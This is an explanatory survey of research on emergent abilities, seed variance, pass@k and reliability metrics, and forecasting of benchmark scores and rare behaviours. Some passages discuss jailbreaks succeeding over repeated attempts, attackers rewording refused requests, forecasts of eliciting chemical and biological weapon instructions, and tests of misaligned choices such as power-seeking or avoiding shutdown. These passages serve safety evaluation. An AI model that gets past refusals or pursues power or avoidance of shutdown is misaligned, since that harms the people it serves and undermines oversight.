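Scaling charts usually show one training run for each model size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (revised February 2026) reports results from training the same model repeatedly with different random seeds. The seed determines the starting parameters and the order of the training data.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. The smallest models all failed. At many larger sizes, the runs split into two clusters, one with high test accuracy and one with low.

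As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the mean accuracy rose much more smoothly. The share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the mean accuracy of those runs also rose gradually. The one exception was a sudden change between two-layer and three-layer models.

The same runs can produce both patterns. In a made-up example, a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores 0%, and the chance of success rises steadily with model size.

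| Model size | Runs that succeed | Mean score | Most common score | Chance of first success here, with one run per size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 40% | 36% | 0% | 32% |
| 3 | 60% | 54% | 90% | 29% |
| 4 | 80% | 72% | 90% | 15% |

Anyone who trains one model of each size will almost certainly see a jump from 0% to 90%, but the size at which it appears is largely luck. On a second task, counting, the researchers trained 250 seeds per size, and some seeds gave a sudden jump while others gave nearly a straight line.

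Exact match could have created the two clusters, so the researchers also used a continuous metric. For each test example $x$, they took the loss on the worst token and then averaged over the test set $X$:

$$\text{Error} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \max_i \, \ell(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on token $i$ given the correct tokens before it. The addition runs still formed two clusters.

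However, a continuous metric can also create clusters. Suppose the logit differences of many runs follow a single bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. About a third of the runs then give the correct answer a probability below 0.1, another third give it more than 0.9, and the rest are spread thinly in between. Loss has less of this problem because it keeps rising as failing runs get worse, but it still squeezes successful runs together near zero. This may matter for the counting task, where the losses of the failing runs formed only a broad hump.

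That explanation is less likely for the experiment on real language models. The researchers took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU practice questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mix, although an appendix lists 20 runs for some of the larger model's results.

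With 5% MMLU questions in the mix, most of the smaller models scored close to 0%. With 10%, they split into one cluster near 0% and another at 25% or above. With more than 20%, all of them scored around chance or better. The larger model already scored around chance or better in every run at 10%.

In the 10% mix, the smaller models also split into clusters by loss. A statistical test for a single peak gave a p-value below 0.001, so the clusters are very unlikely to be chance variation around one peak. A model that assigns equal probability to the four letters has a loss of 1.39, far from the region near zero where loss flattens. In the 5% mix, models formed clusters by loss even when their accuracies were all near zero. But the loss on the training text had one smooth peak across the 80 runs.

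The two clusters differ mainly in whether the models had relearned to answer with a letter. Guessing on a four-option test gives about 25%, so a score near 0% means that the model isn't giving answers in the required form. Few conclusions about knowledge or reasoning follow from this split.

A third experiment tested grammar. Turning "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question requires moving the main verb's auxiliary ("Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"), not the first auxiliary in the sentence. The training questions fitted both rules, and the researchers varied how many other sentences in the data favoured the correct one. With 80 seeds per setting, many models ended up applying one rule or the other almost consistently. Here the mean accuracy across seeds jumped from near 0% to 80% when a tenth of those other sentences favoured the correct rule.

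Model size also had an unexpected effect. When 90% of those sentences favoured the correct rule, three-layer models clustered around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. Depending on the seed, a larger model could therefore do far worse than a smaller one.

Both sides of the dispute need to revise their accounts in light of these results. Schaeffer and colleagues expected continuous metrics to smooth out the jumps, but here individual runs differ sharply in loss as well as accuracy. Wei and colleagues described a critical scale at which an ability appears, but a model may be able to learn the task at a much smaller size and fail to do so in most runs. Training only one model per size will therefore usually overestimate the minimum size. There is still a minimum, since one-layer models of every width failed the counting task on longer sequences despite near-perfect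 accuracy at the trained lengths.

Random variation can also explain some cases where performance falls before it rises. Mean accuracy on counting first fell and then recovered as the researchers widened the models. The successful runs improved throughout, and the mean fell only because fewer runs succeeded.

How far this extends to large models is unclear. The synthetic models were tiny, and resetting two layers of a trained model only roughly approximates retraining it from scratch. If it does extend, a smooth average will be of little use to a developer who can afford only one large run, because that run's result will fall in one cluster or the other.

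### Sudden learning during a single run

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for similar variation in ordinary pretraining. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size and checkpoints every 1,000 steps for most of training. They tested four simple abilities with one prompt each: copying a string, repeating a word seen earlier, continuing a numbered list, and identifying the indirect object ("Mary", in the example about John and Mary).

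Some of the smallest models never learned to copy the string, while all the models with 160 or 410 million parameters did. Learning times varied widely across seeds, but larger models learned it earlier on average. In the plotted runs, the probability of the correct token stayed very low for a long time and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

The researchers then looked for the cause in the attention heads. A head's attention pattern is the weights that determine how much it draws on each earlier token. The researchers took these patterns from the first checkpoint with an ability and patched them into the checkpoint just before it, one head at a time. They ranked the heads by how much the correct token's probability rose. Patching the top 16 together recovered most of the gap between the two checkpoints. For the copying ability, one of the top heads had learned to attend to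 the previous token and another to the place in the text that the model had to copy from. Before the jump, both had spread their attention almost evenly.

This is good evidence that the attention patterns were what was missing. It is weaker evidence that those 16 heads perform the task in general, because the researchers chose and tested them on the same prompt. When they repeated the selection with other copying prompts in the largest model, the sets of heads overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for random sets.

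Baherwani and colleagues take the probability curves as proof that abilities arise sharply even under a continuous metric. The curves can't fully support that, because probability hardly changes while the correct answer is unlikely. If the log-odds of the correct token rose from −12 to −3 over half of the training run, its probability would only rise from 0.000006 to 0.05. The final jump is harder to attribute to the metric, since going from 0.1 to 0.9 between two checkpoints requires the log-odds to rise by 4.4. The curves therefore show that the final rise was fast, but only a plot of log-probability could show whether a long period of improvement came before it.

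Their synthetic experiments do include loss curves. In one, a small transformer was given 16 random bits and had to predict 16 more. Each new bit depended on whether three particular earlier bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Until it learned the rule, the model could only guess, giving the correct bit a probability of 0.5, which is a loss of 0.69. Loss at that level would have shown small improvements, but the loss on each bit stayed level and then dropped suddenly. In the case the researchers examined closely, two attention heads began attending to the right three bits within the same 500 steps. When the researchers pushed the model's attention towards the right bits from the start, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

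The task may explain these drops, though scoring cannot. A model that has found only two of the three bits can do no better than guess whether their total is odd or even. Any task where partial knowledge doesn't improve the model's guesses will produce a plateau.

In the other synthetic task, each cell in a row changed according to its own colour and those of its neighbours, so finding some of the relevant cells should help. Learning was smooth on short rows but abrupt on long ones, although the rule was no more complex. With 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps unless the researchers guided their attention. Long contexts alone can evidently make learning abrupt. Baherwani and colleagues caution that they tested only elementary abilities in small models, and that the patterns in both tasks depend on fixed positions, while those in natural language often depend on content.

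### Gradual change behind a sudden score

A model can change internally while its loss stays flat. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Boaz Barak and colleagues studied the same kind of odd-or-even task, and their networks also went through long plateaus followed by sudden drops in error. During the plateaus, training steadily strengthened the networks' response to the relevant bits, but neither loss nor accuracy reflected this.

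The best-known case is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but starts to get new examples right only much later. A standard task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a network trained on this task used trigonometric identities. They then defined progress measures, quantities calculated from the network's internals that track how far this mechanism has developed. The mechanism grew gradually while performance on new examples was still poor. Performance jumped once the mechanism was complete and the network had lost the parts that memorised answers.

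The jump in grokking remains under a continuous output metric, because it appears in the loss on new examples as well as in accuracy. Such a metric can show that a model's behaviour changed quickly, but researchers need to measure the mechanism behind that behaviour before making claims about it.

Progress measures are hard to use as a warning of an ability that nobody has seen yet, because researchers usually derive them by analysing the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Grokking experiments use small datasets and many passes over the same examples, and nobody has shown that their quantitative results carry over to the pretraining of large language models.

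In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues found a related pattern in language models. They measured how much a model gains from a longer context by subtracting its loss on the 50th token from its loss on the 500th. This score changed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, while total loss showed only a small bump. Over the same period, the models developed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict what followed it. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* also cites controlled experiments in which many heads became induction heads gradually, and their combined effect produced the sharp change. The heads that Baherwani and colleagues studied seemed to change abruptly, so the pattern may differ between models and tasks.

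### No jump across thousands of models

The main evidence on the other side comes from a 2025 paper by Kun Sun and Rong Wang. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang analysed results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition as model size increased. Scores rose and fell gradually, and gains became unpredictable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones.

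The leaderboard's scores are mostly accuracies, so this is a case where an all-or-nothing metric produced no jump. *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (Sun, Wang and Søgaard, 2024), an earlier paper on the smaller set of results, reports that the models came from about a dozen groups of architectures and that 63% were fine-tuned versions of other models. If each group jumps at a different size, pooling them will spread the jumps out. The analysis related scores to the number of parameters and ignored the amount of training data. Its statistical method fits a smooth curve to the scores, so it is poorly suited to finding a break.

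Sun and Wang's result is therefore compatible with sudden changes in individual model families or runs. We would also expect a gradual average across many models if the chance of success rises gradually with size. But the result is evidence against the idea that an ability appears at one critical number of parameters in language models generally.

### Checks for an underlying transition

Researchers can use the following checks, roughly in order of effort, to find out whether a sudden rise on a chart is only an apparent threshold.

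1. Rescore the same outputs with a continuous metric, and mark the score that a model would get by ignoring the questions. Improvement that stops at that mark isn't progress on the task.
2. Plot the logit difference between correct and wrong answers from well before the jump. If it climbs steadily throughout, the scoring explains most of the jump.
3. Estimate the success rate per step and calculate what it implies for the whole task. If the result matches the observed curve, an underlying transition is unnecessary to explain it.
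4. Split the results by difficulty, by the position of the correct option, and by whether the answer was in the required form. A jump may come from trends that stopped cancelling, or from a model learning to answer with a letter.
5. Add questions until the weakest models score above zero, and add model sizes or checkpoints around the jump. A gradual rise will spread out over the new points, while an abrupt one will stay within a narrower and narrower interval.
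6. Train several models of the same size with different seeds. Five runs will miss an even split between two clusters about 6% of the time, and will miss a cluster that contains a tenth of all runs 59% of the time. Where full runs cost too much, resetting and retraining the last layers gives a rough idea.
7. Find the components that changed during the jump, patch them into an earlier checkpoint, and measure the effect on prompts that played no part in choosing them. If the ability appears, those components were what the earlier model lacked.
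8. If the mechanism is known, measure it at every checkpoint. Steady growth before the jump means that the behaviour changed suddenly but the mechanism did not.

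## How does the number of attempts change a measured capability?

Most of the scores discussed so far come from a single attempt at each question. In practice people can often try again, and sometimes they need a model to succeed every time. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Then

$$\text{Pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{All-}k\text{ reliability} = p^k$$

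Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, which is $1-(1-p)^k$. All-k reliability, which some papers write as pass^k, is the probability that all $k$ succeed, which is $p^k$.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one of 10 | At least one of 100 | All of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 0% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | 0% |
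| 50% | 99.9% | 100% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| 99% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

A model with a 2% success rate looks almost useless on a single attempt, but it will probably succeed at least once in 100 attempts. More attempts also create more chances to fail, so a model with a 90% success rate, which looks dependable, will more often than not fail at least once in eight attempts.

The number of attempts also moves the apparent threshold on a scaling chart. Suppose the log-odds of success on a single attempt rise by 1 with every doubling of training compute. The single-attempt success rate, $p$, reaches 50% when the log-odds are 0. Pass@100 reaches 50% five doublings earlier, when $p$ is only 0.7%, and all-100 reliability reaches 50% five doublings later, when $p$ is 99.3%. The same steady improvement therefore gives pass@100 and all-100 reliability apparent thresholds that are about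 a thousandfold apart in compute.

### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of attempts

Evaluators don't know $p$, so they have to estimate pass@k from $n$ recorded attempts, $c$ of them successful. The standard estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's Codex model:

$$\widehat{\text{Pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

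The estimate of pass@$k$ is the share of all possible sets of $k$ recorded attempts that contain at least one success. With one success in ten attempts, half of all sets of five include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%.

Putting the observed rate, $c/n$, straight into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives a result that is too low on average, because overestimating $p$ raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. In the example, this method gives 41%. For all-k reliability, using the observed rate from a handful of runs as $p$ tends to give a result that is too high. The unbiased estimate is the share of sets of $k$ attempts that contain only successes, $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With nine successes in ten attempts, using the observed rate puts the chance of eight successes in a row at 43%, but the unbiased estimate is 20%.

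Averaging success rates over problems before applying the formulas causes larger errors. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. If its success rate had been 28.8% on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them with 100 attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues show three of the problems, with success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The table compares the correct averages for these three with the results of putting their mean success rate, 36%, into the formulas.

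| | Problem by problem | From the mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@100 | 80% | 100% |
| All-8 reliability | 14% | 0.03% |

A published average from single attempts is therefore not enough to work out either of the other scores.

Measured capability also depends on sampling settings such as temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax. A higher temperature makes a model's outputs more varied. For one Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, where variety helps because only one of the 100 attempts has to work. Comparing models at a single temperature can therefore favour one value of $k$ over another.

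### Why the average follows a power law

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%. For most models and tasks, the logarithm of the share of problems solved roughly followed a power law in the number of attempts.

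This is odd, because on any one problem the chance of failure falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. If $p$ is 0.5, ten attempts leave a 0.1% chance of failure and twenty leave one in a million. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that failure did fall exponentially on individual problems, and explained the power law by the spread of success rates across problems. If $f(p)$ is the density of problems with success rate $p$, then

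$$\text{Average failure rate} = \int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp$$

After $k$ attempts, most of the problems still unsolved have a success rate below about $1/k$. If the density near zero has the form $f(p) \approx C p^{b-1}$, the share of such problems shrinks as $k^{-b}$, and the integral works out to

$$\text{Average failure rate} \approx C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

where $\Gamma(b)$ is a constant that depends on $b$. For instance, if success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is exactly $1/(k+1)$, so it takes 99 attempts to get failures down to 1%. The hardest problems keep the average from falling faster.

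Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, a power law in the average requires this kind of density near zero. This result explains an exception in earlier data on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse. For one Llama model, failures fell faster than any power law. Every prompt in the test eventually worked on that model, so no group of very hard cases slowed the fall in the average.

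The law cannot hold indefinitely if some problems are impossible. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, a large Llama model never reached 100% on a set of school maths problems because the answer key contained one wrong answer. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* that the number of attempts also affects how pass rates depend on training compute.

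### What a user has besides attempts

A pass@k score reflects what a user can get from a model only if the user can recognise the successful attempt. When a version of Codex wrote 100 solutions to each problem, at least one passed the tests on 77.5% of problems. Choosing the solution with the highest average log-probability per token, which doesn't require the tests, solved 44.5%, compared with 37.7% for a single attempt. So only about a sixth of the gain was available to a user who couldn't check the answers.

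The gap between how often a model produces a right answer and how often a user can pick it out grows with the number of attempts. Brown and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solve maths problems, and the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the best way of choosing a final answer without the answer key, by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, improved only from 40.50% to 41.41%. How much this limits users depends on how easily they can check each attempt. Someone who uses a model to break into a computer sees at once whether an attempt worked, but someone who asks for a laboratory procedure may have to carry out each version to find out.

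The other assumption is that attempts are independent and have the same success rate. Suppose half of all users word a request in a way that never works, and the other half word it in a way that works 4% of the time. The average success rate is 2%, but if users keep repeating their own wording, only 49% of them succeed within 100 attempts, not the formula's 87%. But users who learn from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts. Failures can also have consequences that pass@k doesn't measure, such as a locked account, an alerted defender or a deleted file.

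The cost of an attempt also varies between models. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.62% of issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 24.00% for $39. Comparing the models at equal $k$ would have hidden the fact that DeepSeek could solve more issues for less money. Because attempts differ in cost, the number allowed in a dangerous-capability test should reflect what an attacker could afford.

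All-k reliability likewise covers only part of what users mean by reliable. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes reliability as consistent performance over time and across repetitions, and distinguishes it from robustness, which is success when conditions change. Running the same prompt eight times in one afternoon measures consistency across repetitions, but not consistency over time or robustness.

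### Rankings that reverse

A model that outscores another with one attempt per problem can score lower with a hundred. Suppose model A has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of ten problems, while model B has a 50% chance on five of them and never solves the others. With one attempt, B scores 25% and A scores 10%. From seven attempts onwards A is ahead, and with 100 it solves practically all the problems while B stays at 50%.

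*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports reversals of this kind between models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, a model attempts problems, a program checks the results, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original (base) models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes a model's existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. By contrast, a model trained on written solutions from a stronger model beat its base model at every number of attempts.

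*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same reversal in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives the percentage of problems the model solved on two maths tests before and after training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Attempts | MATH-500, base | MATH-500, trained | AIME 2025, base | AIME 2025, trained |
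|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5 | 77.5 | 7.4 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 83.8 | 84.6 | 16.0 | 19.1 |
| 8 | 88.2 | 86.6 | 20.9 | 22.6 |
| 16 | 90.8 | 88.3 | 26.4 | 26.3 |
| 256 | 96.2 | 93.0 | 53.3 | 46.7 |

AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so the last gap on that test amounts to two questions.

Lucky guesses can inflate scores at high $k$. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on problems that the models rarely solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems on a school maths test and for 5 of 6 on AIME 2024. They also found reversals in programming, where a wrong solution is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck.

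*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputes this, reporting that a base model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning. It proposes counting an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and the base and trained models compared differently under that metric. However, another language model judged the reasoning, and its errors also accumulate over many attempts. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of flawed solutions will accept at least one of 256 flawed solutions about 92% of the time. The researchers tried to limit this by judging each solution several times and also reporting results that required every judgement to agree.

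Chen, Zheng and colleagues accept the reversal but not the conclusion. The value of a small increase in $p$ for pass@k is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

which is close to zero once $p$ is well above $1/k$. In their set-up, the model makes eight attempts at each training problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is already practically 100%. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so lower pass@256 on other problems. (One success in eight is weaker evidence than this suggests. A problem with a true rate of 0.5% will occasionally produce one, and its pass@256 is only 72%.)

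If the researchers are right, pass@256 could fall even while the model learns to solve new problems. They found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but a larger number that it had solved were no longer solved. Some of the gains may be due to chance, since a model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem fails 256 times in a row 60% of the time. In a second, more convincing experiment, they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. Training on problems that the model already solved tended to lower it. With longer training, average pass@1 on two tests barely rose, from 37.3% after the 5th pass through the data to 37.7% after the 20th, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

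Other work from 2026 also suggests that the outcome depends on the training method. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a partly pretrained model, but slightly lowered pass@32 when the model had first studied worked solutions to the same questions. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for three model families. Its method has a teacher guide the model on problems near or beyond the model's limit, so some of the new ability may come from the teacher. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training helps on problems where the model's most common answer is right and hurts on problems where the right answer appears but isn't the most common. In contrast, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the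 Mind* (November 2026) finds that the training changed a model's output probabilities rather than its internal representations of errors in arithmetic reasoning.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so in principle any model will solve any problem if it can make enough attempts. However, both groups discarded the least probable tokens when sampling, which can turn a tiny probability into exactly zero. If training raises a success rate from one in a million to one in ten, the ability looks new to someone who allows 256 attempts, but not to someone who allows ten million. The evidence so far supports only the claim that common forms of this training reduce pass@k at high $k$ in models of up to 32 billion parameters, while some other forms don't. Either way, the trained models are better for a user who makes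 one attempt.

### Success rates too low to observe

When a model fails all $n$ attempts at a task, the highest success rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is about $3/n$. After 100 failures, the limit is about 3%. A model with a 3% success rate has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 100 attempts, so a test with no successes may be weak evidence of what a persistent user could achieve.

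For a whole benchmark, one option is to model how success rates vary across tasks. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues fit a distribution to the results and use the number of tasks with no successes to estimate how many have very low success rates. In simulations, this gave about a tenth of the error of extending the observed curve. But the method cannot be used to identify which unsolved tasks are nearly solvable, and the results depend on the assumed shape of the distribution where there are no observations.

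For a single task, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two methods in 2024, as part of a set of dangerous-capability tests. The milestone method divides a task into stages $M_1, \ldots, M_n$ and starts the model at each stage as if it had completed the ones before:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(M_1)\prod_{i=1}^{n-1} P(M_{i+1} \mid M_i)$$

Suppose a task has two stages, each with a 5% success rate, so the overall rate is 0.25%. In 100 full runs, the model would most likely never succeed, and the standard error would be 0.5 percentage points. Testing each stage 100 times takes roughly the same computation and reduces the standard error to about 0.16 points.

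The expert-assisted method, called expert best-of-N, is for tasks where the model gets stuck. At each step the model proposes several continuations, which the evaluators sort by probability, and a human expert picks the first one that makes progress. If the expert's choices have positions $i_1, \ldots, i_k$ in these lists, the estimate is

$$P(\text{success}) \approx \prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{i_j(i_j+1)}$$

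*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on ten multi-step tasks that the models solved often enough for direct measurement. The milestone method worked well when success required completing every milestone in order, with nine of the ten true rates inside the 97.5% confidence intervals. When only the final answer had to be right, seven of the ten true rates fell outside the intervals, and the method consistently underestimated success. Models can often reach the answer while skipping or reordering milestones, which the method does not account for. The researchers chose highly sequential tasks, which favour the method, so they expect larger errors on open-ended work such as debugging a large program.

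The expert method did worse, with estimates that were consistently too low and had little correlation with the true rates. Much of this is due to the formula, which multiplies the estimate by 1/2 at each step even if the expert always accepts the first continuation. A model that never makes a mistake on a ten-step task would get an estimated success rate of about 0.1%. Both methods make a model seem less capable than it is, which is the more dangerous kind of error in a safety test.

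### From a small test to a large deployment

A developer may also want to know whether a rare behaviour will appear among the millions of requests that a public model receives. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, at Anthropic and other institutions, base such forecasts on each request's elicitation probability $p_i$, the probability that the model's response to it shows the behaviour. With one response to each of $n$ requests, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

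$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

which is pass@k with a different success rate for each attempt. Most of the risk often comes from a few requests with unusually high probabilities, so the method forecasts how high those will be in a larger sample:

1. Measure the elicitation probability of each request in a small test set.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of requests that score above $\psi$.
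4. Extend the line to the score that only one request in $n$ exceeds, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line means that $-\log p$ for the worst request in $n$ falls as a power law in $n$. Suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1%. Then $-\log p$ has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in $n$, the worst request in 100,000 will have a probability of about 2%, and the worst in a million about 5%.

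The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four Claude models from 2024. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, calculated from token log-probabilities. This let them measure probabilities far too small to observe by sampling, but it left out every other wording of the same instructions. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

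The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that figure and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the ones that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude in a smaller experiment that sampled full responses and checked them for a key term. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though a model's choices there may not match its behaviour in open-ended situations.

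Jones and colleagues forecast behavior only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test. They also assumed that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. An attacker who rewrites a request after each refusal breaks that assumption and could reach a much higher elicitation probability than forecast.

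## Can a test score be predicted before a larger model is trained?

Jones and colleagues forecast rare behaviour in a model that already exists, but developers would also like to know how a model will score before they train it. They usually train a series of small models, fit a curve (a scaling law) to the results and extend it to the planned size. This works well for predicting the loss on ordinary text but less reliably for test scores, partly because of the steps that turn a loss into a score.

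### Where the signal fades

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues followed those steps for five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. At each stage of the scoring, they calculated how strongly each question's score correlated with training compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct option. Converting log-probabilities to probabilities left the rank correlations unchanged, because it preserves order. Rescaling the probabilities so that the options summed to 1 cut the share to about 40%, and accuracy lowered it further. The Brier score did not restore the correlations, because it uses the rescaled probabilities. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

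The log-probability of the correct option depends only on that option, while every later score also depends on the wrong options. The table shows an invented four-option question and four models of increasing size.

| Model | Correct option | Strongest wrong option | Other two together | Correct option after rescaling | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 1% | 50% | Right |
| 2 | 4% | 10% | 2% | 25% | Wrong |
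| 3 | 8% | 6% | 2% | 50% | Right |
| 4 | 16% | 20% | 4% | 40% | Wrong |

The probability of the correct option doubles with each model, so its log-probability rises in equal steps of 0.69. Even a perfect extension of that trend would not show whether a fifth model will get the question right, because that also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. In the real data, correct and wrong options tended to gain probability together as compute grew. But for any given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. The researchers suggest forecasting every wrong option on every question separately, but leave open whether that is feasible.

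Accuracy does poorly partly because it can only be 0 or 1 on a single question. Even a question that switches from wrong to right exactly once, with no noise, has a rank correlation below 0.75 if fewer than about a quarter of the models lie on one side of the switch. This doesn't explain the drop from 90% to 40%, which happens between two continuous scores. The correlations are also for single questions, and an average over a whole benchmark can be steadier. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues reply that the fluctuations don't simply cancel, because moving probability from one wrong option to another matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the right answer.

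### Sampling until an answer passes

When a model writes its own answer rather than choosing from a list, the main obstacle to prediction is that small models score zero. Hu and colleagues measured success rates of around 1 in 100,000 with a method called PassUntil. For each question, the evaluator draws answers until $r$ of them pass, then estimates the success rate as $r/K$, where $K$ is the number of attempts. Harder questions take more attempts, up to a cap of about 100,000.

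To save computation, the researchers set $r$ to 1 or 2. With so few successes, the estimate is too high on average, because a lucky early success produces a very high estimate. If the true rate is 0.1%, the estimate averages almost 0.7% when sampling stops at the first success and about 0.2% when it stops at the second. Some of this bias cancels when the researchers compare a forecast with a result measured in the same way.

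Hu and colleagues then derived a curve for the success rate. Like Schaeffer and colleagues in their account of emergent abilities, they assumed that the loss per token falls towards zero as a power of the number of parameters $N$, which gives

$$\text{Success rate} \approx e^{-cN^{-\alpha}}$$

and taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line:

$$\log(-\log(\text{success rate})) = \log c - \alpha \log N$$

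In the earlier example of a 20-token answer, exact match follows this formula with $\alpha$ at about 0.3, so the five scores that seemed to rise suddenly lie on a straight line on the transformed axes.

The researchers trained two series of models on different data and used those with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the success rates of a model with 2.4 billion. They made one forecast from the average success rate on each test and another by fitting each question separately, also using the loss on questions that the small models almost never solved.

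| Test | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast question by question | Relative error of the latter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, series 1 | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, series 2 | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding, series 2 | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, series 2 | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% | 19% |

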